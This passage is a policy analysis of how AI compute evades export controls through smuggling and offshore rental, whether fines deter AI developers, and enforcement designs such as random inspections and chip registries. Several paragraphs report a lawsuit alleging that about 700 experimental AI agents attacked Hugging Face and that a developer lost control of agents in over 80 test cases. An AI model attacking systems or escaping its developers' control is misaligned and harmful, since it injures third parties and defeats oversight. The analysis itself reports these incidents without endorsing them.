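Epoch AI's cases also provide rare direct evidence of the cost of moving. One batch of about 4,800 chips, worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price, resold for $230 million. Another batch of about 2,000 chips, worth $50 million, resold for $103 million. The buyers, who couldn't get the chips legally at any price, paid 28% and 106% extra. A developer facing a modest fine would probably not pay that much to avoid it.

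### The main cases

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. They also allege that the front company had no room for most of the servers it ordered and that most of them went to China through brokers.

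The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips aren't necessarily in China. Location checks on exported chips, such as those proposed in the Chip Security Act, are meant to catch such discrepancies sooner. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are now examining whether officials mishandled the investigation.

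Other cases are much smaller. A plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that passed through the company Hao Global, and another case involves 400 older chips. Most of the allegations on the list had not been proven in court when Epoch AI published it in April 2026. If either of the two big cases failed, the known total would fall by more than a third.

Far less smuggling appears in public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, draws on trade data and Chinese government records. Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million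 between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi says these figures almost certainly understate the amount of smuggling. An authority that relied on such records alone would have concluded that very little compute had moved.

### Foreign subsidiaries and the growth of Malaysia

A Chinese company can also have a subsidiary abroad buy chips and keep them there. The Commerce Department addressed such purchases in guidance on 31 May 2026. Subsidiaries in the United States are harder to control because, as Tan explains, a sale to a company operating there is not an export, whoever owns it.

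There is no good estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries have bought, and trade figures don't separate them from other buyers. Taiwan, where companies assemble many AI servers, exported $3.4 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. American cloud companies were building data centres in Malaysia during the same period, and some buyers were stocking up before an expected US rule, so subsidiaries may account for only part of the increase. A given shipment could serve Malaysian customers, a Chinese subsidiary, a Chinese tenant or a smuggler.

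Measuring displaced compute raises the same problem as choosing a catchment area in a study of crime displacement. Malaysia is an obvious place to look, but its computing capacity was going to grow anyway, and the controls reached every similar country, so none can serve as a comparison.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips outside China avoids the smuggler's markup and the risk of prosecution. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

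Larger companies have done the same remotely. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, Tan writes, and at least 11 organisations linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia were for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up working on financial and scientific AI. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips.

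Tan doubts that a rental like INF Tech's is big enough to train a frontier model, but Tencent's single, lawful contract provided enough computing for a training run that both EU and California law would count as large. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 B200s are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. If each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 11 weeks.

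These are the clearest examples so far of developers moving training across a border because of a government's rules. They settle one point in the earlier dispute by showing that large training runs can move despite distance, data transfer and the need for thousands of chips in one place.

The Chinese developers who moved had a strong reason, though, because they were trying to get better hardware. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less stable and less well documented. A developer leaving a monitored country, by contrast, might have to accept worse hardware or wait for it.

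The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026. It forecast in October that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language summary. China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period, with cloud rentals supplying over 40% of the growth. The forecast came before the United States restricted these rentals.

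### How much was displaced and how much prevented

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity largely from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

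| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | about 6,000 |
| Tencent's rental in Japan | about 37,500 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 81,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee | about 1.1 million |
| All compute available to China in October 2026 | 4.6 million |

Smuggling was small by world standards but a major source of chips for China. By these estimates, all the chips smuggled into the country through 2025 would fill a little over half of one American data centre, or eight sites the size of Horinger.

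The amount of compute the controls kept from China can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how much it would have had without them. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation. They imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had acquired about 1.2 million by buying legally or making its own. Suppose that without the controls China would have had a fifth of the world's compute, or 4.4 million. The controls would then have reduced its legal supply by 3.2 million, and smuggling would have replaced 0.66 million of that, or 21%.

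| China's assumed share of world compute without controls | Compute China would have had | Loss through legal channels | Replaced by smuggling | Replaced if rentals of 1 million are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 1.0 million | 66% | More than all of it |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 21% | 52% |
| 30% | 6.6 million | 5.4 million | 12% | 31% |

The assumed shares are invented. The 10% row looks too low, since China already had more than 8% with the controls in place, and its buyers probably wouldn't pay double for smuggled chips if the shortfall were that small. The last column probably exaggerates displacement at the end of 2025, because it uses the 2026 rental figure and some Chinese companies would have rented abroad anyway to serve foreign customers. On the other hand, the 1.2 million includes Chinese chips that developers bought only because they couldn't get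 American ones.

After those corrections, displacement probably cancelled between a fifth and a half of the loss. That is more than in most policing studies but less than the 80 to 100% implied by the early bank treaties. This estimate fits the model of moving costs, because these buyers had a lot to gain and several ways to get chips, but smuggling was expensive and foreign data centres had limited room.

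Chinese manufacturers have not filled the rest of the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and they attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in expanding to the export controls.

US licensing decisions may matter more than any leak in the export controls. Since January 2026 the government has considered applications to sell China the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would be four and a half times what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China over two years.

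Restricting China's access to compute has also not left its models far behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. It attributes this partly to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a form of displacement by method, because a developer short of chips substitutes another developer's training run for part of its own, and a regulator that measured only compute would not detect it.

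### The dispute over closing the rental gap

Members of Congress have tried for several years to restrict offshore rental. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version. The revised bill would expand the definition of an export to include remote access to controlled chips. BIS could then require licences for cloud services and seek civil or criminal penalties against providers that broke the rules. The bill would cover data centres in the United States and abroad.

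Supporters say it makes little sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting it by the hour, since a rented chip trains a model just as well. They also argue that rentals help Chinese developers compete with the American companies that paid for much of the underlying research. They add that if Chinese companies had no other source of advanced computing, permission to buy chips would be worth more to Beijing in negotiations.

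Opponents reply, according to Tan, that the United States can cut off rentals only once, so doing it now would give up a threat that might be more useful later. They also argue that it would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. China could also retaliate. After the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

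Another objection is that a Chinese developer renting from an American cloud provider may be easier to watch than one using smuggled chips at home, because US law lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. This is a good argument for tolerating rentals from American companies, but a weaker one for tolerating rentals from foreign companies, which Chinese developers seem to have preferred partly to avoid US surveillance.

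The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began a review, described in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials listed countries with black markets that supplied China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies rented chips. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because the rentals were legal. Stanciuc also reported doubts about whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, because its powers concern the movement of goods.

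In November, BIS acted without waiting for Congress by attaching the restriction to the chips. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, attributes the timing largely to the Megaspeed scandal. The chairman of the House China committee welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying China had exploited such gaps for years. BIS did not quantify the problem, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

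Several details respond to the kinds of displacement that had already happened:

- The rule looks at where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese.
- It adds up the computing power of data centres that work together.
- It applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.
- It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

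"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's rental would be more than seven times the limit. At 40% use, a site at the limit would need over a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's, so the rule leaves little room for a large training run just below its limit.

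The rule controls exports and transfers of chips, so it doesn't appear to reach chips that an American company already uses in the United States. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign rentals would send Chinese customers to the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would close that route, but Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December 2026. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published two days earlier, Rhodium Group considers strict enforcement and a bargain with China as possible paths for US policy, but thinks something in between is more likely.

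The work of running finished models has already moved partly beyond the reach of the export controls. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and Bresnick writes that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to customers. DeepSeek needs no chips of its own to serve those customers, which leaves more of its scarce supply for training.

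It is too early to see where the rentals will go. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so none of those companies would be forced to leave before mid-February 2027.

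## Whether fines would deter AI developers and cloud providers

EU fines are large enough to make a rich AI developer comply if it sees a fair chance of having to pay. California's fines are so small that a developer concerned only with money would ignore any duty that cost more than a few million dollars to meet. Both laws apply wherever a developer trains its model, which removes much of the reason to train abroad, although a developer that does so may be harder to catch.

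### Why certainty matters more than severity

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), a reprint of the 1968 essay behind the economists' model, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. If they are indifferent to risk, only the expected punishment (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) matters to them, so an authority could save money by catching a tenth as many offenders and raising the fine tenfold.

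Becker mentioned that people with experience of the courts believed offenders respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to a change in its size. In his model this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk. Cautious offenders should fear a large, rare fine more than a small, frequent one.

Research mostly supports the view that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", as the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) puts it, summarising a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin examined five studies of the threat of prison. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people with only one such conviction. But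 longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida didn't clearly drop at 18, when penalties rise sharply. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, if any.

Companies facing fines may behave differently from people facing prison. A company's lawyers can look up the maximum penalty and calculate an expected fine, which few 18-year-olds do, so the size of the penalty may matter more to companies. But one of Nagin's explanations would apply to companies too. People who are arrested can lose their standing with friends, family and employers, whatever sentence they receive. A developer caught breaking a safety law could similarly lose customers, investors or staff, even if the fine were small.

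A developer is also less likely to pay a fine than to be discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering a violation, then a 50% chance of proving it, and then an 80% chance of defending the fine on appeal and collecting it. The developer would have only a 20% chance of paying.

### Fines that fail to deter

A fine can't take more than the offender has. A start-up with $30 million left would lose $30 million whether the fine was $30 million or $300 million, so the larger fine deters it no more than the smaller one.

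Other offenders could pay but never do, as with many deforestation fines in Brazil. Nagin describes a randomised trial of ways to collect overdue court fines, in which the imminent threat of jail worked very well, even when the term was short. He concludes that punishment has to be unpleasant as well as certain, though it needn't be severe. A court can't jail a company, but a regulator that can order the company's product off the market can make a comparable threat.

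Offenders may also treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for being ten or more minutes late, and they dropped the fine 12 weeks later. Late pick-ups at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to about 16 with it, and to nearly 19 after it ended. At the other four centres, they fell from 10 to about 8.

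Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed what parents believed. Before the fine, parents who were often late might have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel their child. Afterwards, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

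Later evidence for this finding is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported another rise in lateness, mostly among families who had often been late before the fine. This time the managers agreed to let another economist, Ariel Rubinstein, call them about the study. But in an online experiment published in 2020, people who read about a similar day-care centre said they would be late less often if it introduced a fine, though people may not act as they say they would in a survey. A few Israeli day-care centres are a weak basis for expecting fines to backfire in general. It is better supported that offenders can learn from a small, fixed fine how little they are risking.

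### Penalties in AI and export law

| Law | Who can be fined | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
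| US export controls (civil penalties) | Exporters and others involved in a violation | About $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

The Commission may never impose the EU's maximum fine. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the AI Act's rules on these fines, requires it to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The company has a right to respond before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same maximum applies to a company that obstructs an investigation by withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing the Commission access to a model.

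SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of violation: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million during debate on the bill. New York made a similar cut, amending its law to lower the first-violation penalty from $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

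California and the EU both have a gap in their penalties for heavily funded start-ups with little revenue. If such a start-up trains a model above California's compute threshold, SB 53's basic reporting duties apply to it, but the penalty clause doesn't. In the EU, its maximum fine is €15 million, even if investors have given it billions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered this case better, because it tied penalties to the cost of the computing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

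Export penalties are much harsher. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose the civil penalties in the table and bar a company from exporting. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say $510 million of chips reached China, so a civil penalty of twice their value would be just over $1 billion.

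California can also use older laws. In November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that about 700 of the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The state had earlier said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The lawsuit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

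The case suggests that breaking the law could cost a developer more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Having to surrender profits would also remove the gain from breaking the law, but only for offenders who are caught. A developer with a 20% chance of losing a $100 million profit would still keep $80 million on average.

### When a developer would comply, pay or move

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion and plans a training run that costs $500 million. Training in an unmonitored country would cost 20% more, or an extra $100 million. Complying would cost $40 million in testing, paperwork and delay. These figures are invented, and for simplicity one euro equals one dollar.

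The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. Under SB 53, five violations would cost at most $5 million. A developer that spends $100 million to move its training still sells its model in the EU and remains covered by SB 53, so it must comply or risk a fine. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical law that applies only to training inside a country's borders.

| Law | Chance of paying | Cost of complying ($m) | Expected fine ($m) | Cost if it moves ($m) | Cheapest choice |
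|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 20% | 40 | 60 | 140 | Comply |
| EU AI Act | 10% | 40 | 30 | 130 | Risk the fine |
| SB 53 | 20% | 40 | 1 | 101 | Risk the fine |
| SB 53 | 100% | 40 | 5 | 105 | Risk the fine |
| EU AI Act with costlier duties | 50% | 120 | 150 | 220 | Comply |
| Invented location-based law | 50% | 120 | 150 | 100 | Move |

Under the AI Act, this developer complies if its chance of paying the fine is above 40/300, or about 13%. Under SB 53, even a certain fine would not deter it, because paying $5 million costs less than complying.

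The example is probably unfair to SB 53, because the law's extra requirements may cost the major developers far less than $40 million. According to the law's text, those developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If the extra requirements cost less than the expected fine of $1 million, a developer would comply. SB 53 is therefore better suited to making companies publish what they already know than to making them delay a training run.

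For the EU, the example is optimistic because it assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission fined the developer 0.5% of turnover for a first violation, the expected fine at a 20% chance of being fined would be only $10 million, and the developer would ignore the law. Even after the developer paid, the Commission could ask it to comply and fine it again if it refused. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost much more than the fine.

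The chance of having to pay a fine also varies between duties. Anyone can check whether a company has published a required document. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing and may have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Incidents inside a company are harder to find. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

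Outsiders can't easily check compute totals or internal tests either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage and disclose risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. When nobody outside a company can see whether it is meeting a duty, the deterrent depends on how often government bodies check.

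### Rules tied to a market or to a place

The last two rows of the table have the same duties, chance of paying and fine, but the developer complies in one and moves in the other because the duties are triggered by different things. The AI Act's duties apply to companies selling in the EU, wherever they are based, as the European Commission explains, so the developer would have to stop selling there to escape them. If a fifth of its turnover came from the EU, it would give up $2 billion of sales a year to avoid duties that cost $40 million or $120 million.

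SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model above its compute threshold, and its text doesn't mention where the computers are. A company with offices in San Francisco therefore has the same duties even if it rents its chips in Japan. Collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States would be much harder.

Under the hypothetical law, which applies according to where the data centre is, a developer would stay and risk the fine with a 20% chance of paying it, but would leave if that chance rose to 50%.

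A market-based duty still applies if the developer moves abroad, but the regulator may be less able to detect violations there. Suppose that moving reduced the chance of paying the EU fine from 50% to 5%. The expected fine would fall to $15 million, bringing the total cost of moving to $115 million. Complying would cost $120 million, so the developer would move and break the law from abroad. With these figures, moving is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of paying below about 7%. A market-based law therefore works better for duties that the regulator can check from the finished model or the company's documents than for duties that require evidence from the data centre.

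A duty tied to sales also has little effect on models that nobody sells. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were experimental models being tested. SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

### Fining the cloud provider

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have imposed civil penalties on operators of large computing clusters that failed to carry out its customer checks, but SB 53 has no equivalent. The EU AI Act's fines apply to "providers" of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, not those that rent out the computers. US export controls do penalise suppliers, which now matters to foreign data centres because they need licensed chips to serve Chinese customers.

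The same fine should deter a cloud provider more easily than a developer, because the provider has less to gain. Suppose a law fined providers up to 3% of turnover for failing to report a large training run. A provider with a turnover of $50 billion and a 10% chance of paying the maximum would have an expected fine of $150 million. If it made $100 million in profit from renting out the chips, it would rather report the run or lose the customer than risk the fine. A developer facing the same expected fine might expect the finished model to earn $2 billion, so the fine wouldn't stop it. These figures are invented, but the gap between the rental profit and the value of a frontier model is likely to be large.

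This advantage disappears with smaller providers. One with a turnover of $1 billion would face a maximum fine of $30 million and an expected fine of $3 million, far less than its profit from the same rental. The advantage also disappears when the provider owns part of the developer and shares in the model's success.

The effect of fining a cloud provider depends a lot on what the provider has to do. The provider can count the chips a customer uses, but it usually can't tell whether the customer has assessed the model's risks properly. A provider liable for its customers' safety failures might turn away legitimate customers to protect itself. To avoid a fine for failing to report large runs, a provider would only have to supply information it already has.

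Reports from providers would also raise the developer's own chance of getting caught. If that chance rose from 20% to 80%, the expected EU fine in the example would rise from $60 million to $240 million, and a developer that could comply for $200 million would save money by doing so. But the duty to report would apply only in the country that imposed it. The developer could rent chips from a provider elsewhere for an extra $100 million. Its chance of being fined would fall back to 20%, and its expected total cost would be $160 million, which is less than the cost of complying. Fining providers therefore strengthens a market-based law in the country that imposes the fines, but it also gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

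### Governments and others beyond the reach of fines

A government that trains its own models has little reason to fear these penalties. Fining its own laboratory would only move public money between accounts, and a foreign military laboratory has no turnover on which the EU could base a fine. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity by the US government and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

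Some private organisations are nearly as hard to reach with fines. A foreign company with no customers or assets in Europe or America can ignore a judgment because courts there have nothing to seize. A company that does have customers there may still ignore the fine if its government considers the project important enough to pay it. Criminal groups don't publish their turnover or answer requests for documents.

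The expected fine for these actors is close to zero, so they have no need to move and no financial reason to stop. Restricting the supply of chips can still raise their costs, as it did for buyers of smuggled chips in China.

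## Enforcement designs that reduce displacement, and how to measure it for compute

Authorities can reduce displacement by making it harder for offenders to tell which places and times are safe. In randomised experiments in India and Chile, enforcement worked much better when officers varied where or when they checked. Regulators could apply some of this to monitoring AI training, but they can't keep the reach of a law secret, and no government can send inspectors to every country with data centres.

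### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had hardly ever checked for drunk driving. At each station, the police chief ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations always put their checkpoint on the top-ranked road, others rotated it at random among all three, and a control group held no checkpoints. The campaigns ran for one to three months in 2010 and 2011, on one to three evenings a week. Drivers who failed the test had their vehicle impounded and usually paid a fine of about $50.

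Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the 90 days after it. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its results give them for rotating and fixed checkpoints together.) Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the fall in deaths is significant only at the 10% level. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. These figures cover every road in a station's area, so they include any accidents caused by drunk drivers who switched to another local road.

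Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked the same road, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints held steady.

After the campaign, police held a final check on each station's second-best road. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked that road, yet they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did. This is diffusion of benefits, and it lasted about 39 days. Banerjee and colleagues think drivers assumed that police checking the main road would also be on the next one. In their model of how drivers learn, the drunk drivers went to the third road, where they expected few checks. Nobody counted drunk drivers on that road, and only 60% of stations carried out the final check.

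Banerjee and colleagues also used the model to work out how police should spread 20 checkpoints over 120 days. Given what drivers believed at the time, the best plan put eight on the main road and 12 on the other two roads over 100 days. In simulations, this reduced drunk driving by 67%, or by 72% if police announced the campaign in advance. But if drivers already knew the police strategy from long experience, the best plan was a 20-day campaign with 90% of the checks on the main road. Police would still need the other 10%, because otherwise drivers would know that the other roads had no checks.

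### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between several street markets during the week. In September 2015, the government inspected 83 of the groups and left the other 23 alone. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly assigned the inspected groups to either a regular schedule or varying days, and to either one or two visits a week.

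Vendors could hide hake from inspectors, so instead of relying on inspectors' records, the researchers sent mystery shoppers who posed as customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to the control group. Predictable inspections reduced it by six points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant. Inspecting twice a week seemed to reduce the share less than inspecting once a week (by seven points rather than 16), possibly because vendors learned the inspectors' habits faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

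Vendors sold more hake at the markets where they had not met an inspector. This evidence is weaker because the fisheries agency chose which of a group's markets to visit, rather than selecting them at random. Vendors also hid hake, or put it on ice and claimed that it dated from August. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were doing one or the other. Enforcement reduced sales of openly displayed hake by 18 points, but sales of all hake, including hidden and iced fish, fell by only 13 points, which was not statistically significant.

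Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak looked for displacement to uninspected groups that were nearby, knew inspected vendors or bought from the same fishermen. Sales didn't rise in any of these groups, although the estimates are imprecise. An information campaign aimed at shoppers reduced visible sales by 13 points without prompting vendors to hide anything, and the government later expanded it.

### How far the lessons apply to compute

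Inspections of data centres would work better if their timing were unpredictable. Suppose an inspector visits each site on one day a year. If the date is known in advance, a developer can schedule a 100-day training run to avoid it. If the date is random, the visit has a 27% chance (100/365) of falling during the run. With four random visits, the chance that at least one does rises to about 72%. Continuous reporting by cloud providers would leave no unmonitored periods, and inspectors could then use surprise visits to check whether the reports were true.

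Regulators can keep the timing of inspections secret, but developers are more likely to plan around the law's boundaries, which are public. They resemble the well-informed drivers in the simulation. The best enforcement plan against those drivers put most checks on the busiest road and a few everywhere else. For compute, that would mean watching the largest providers closely and auditing smaller ones occasionally. A country can do this within its borders, but beyond them it needs other governments to cooperate, as tax authorities did before hidden deposits were repatriated in large amounts.

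The Chilean experiment also suggests enforcing at a point that every offender has to pass. Fishermen land their catch at hundreds of villages, often out of inspectors' reach, but consumers buy most hake at street markets. The equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, since a developer can change countries far more easily than it can replace Nvidia as a supplier. This principle has the weakest support of the three, because neither experiment compared enforcement at a bottleneck with enforcement elsewhere. A chip is also useful for years after it leaves the factory, and the sale doesn't reveal who will rent it or whether they will train a large model.

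### Shared records among cloud providers

Pooling usage records would address displacement between providers, including when customers split their computing to stay below the threshold at each one. It would not cover providers outside the pool or developers with their own data centres.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because usage totals show when a developer is training a new model and roughly how large it will be. The largest providers also have stakes in AI developers that compete with their customers. Replacing names with identifiers would offer limited protection, because so few companies train at this scale that rivals could often guess who was behind a very large run. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the records and telling each provider only whether a customer had crossed the threshold. That would also ease the antitrust concern about competitors exchanging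 information.

Identity checks raise a different objection, since a provider might collect personal details from thousands of ordinary customers to find a handful of large ones. Checking only customers above a high threshold would avoid most of this, as long as later governments didn't lower the threshold. Foreign customers may also object to the US government holding records of their work, and some who leave American providers for that reason will not be doing anything illegal.

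### Chip registries

To address displacement through smuggling and resale, a chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, with an update after every sale or move. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips, or 63%. An inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random from a complete register would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.63^10). Even if only a tenth of the chips were missing, 30 random checks would find at least one missing chip 96% of the time. A failed check would start an investigation, because the missing chips might have an innocent explanation, such as being in another warehouse.

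A registry would add paperwork to every resale and show its keeper where other countries' computing capacity is located, which host governments might not want Washington to know. It also can't detect offshore rental, because a rented chip stays where the registry lists it.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the best-known method. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

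maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because either distance or a congested network could cause it. The method doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. GPS would be a poor substitute, since its signals don't penetrate data centre walls and are easy to fake.

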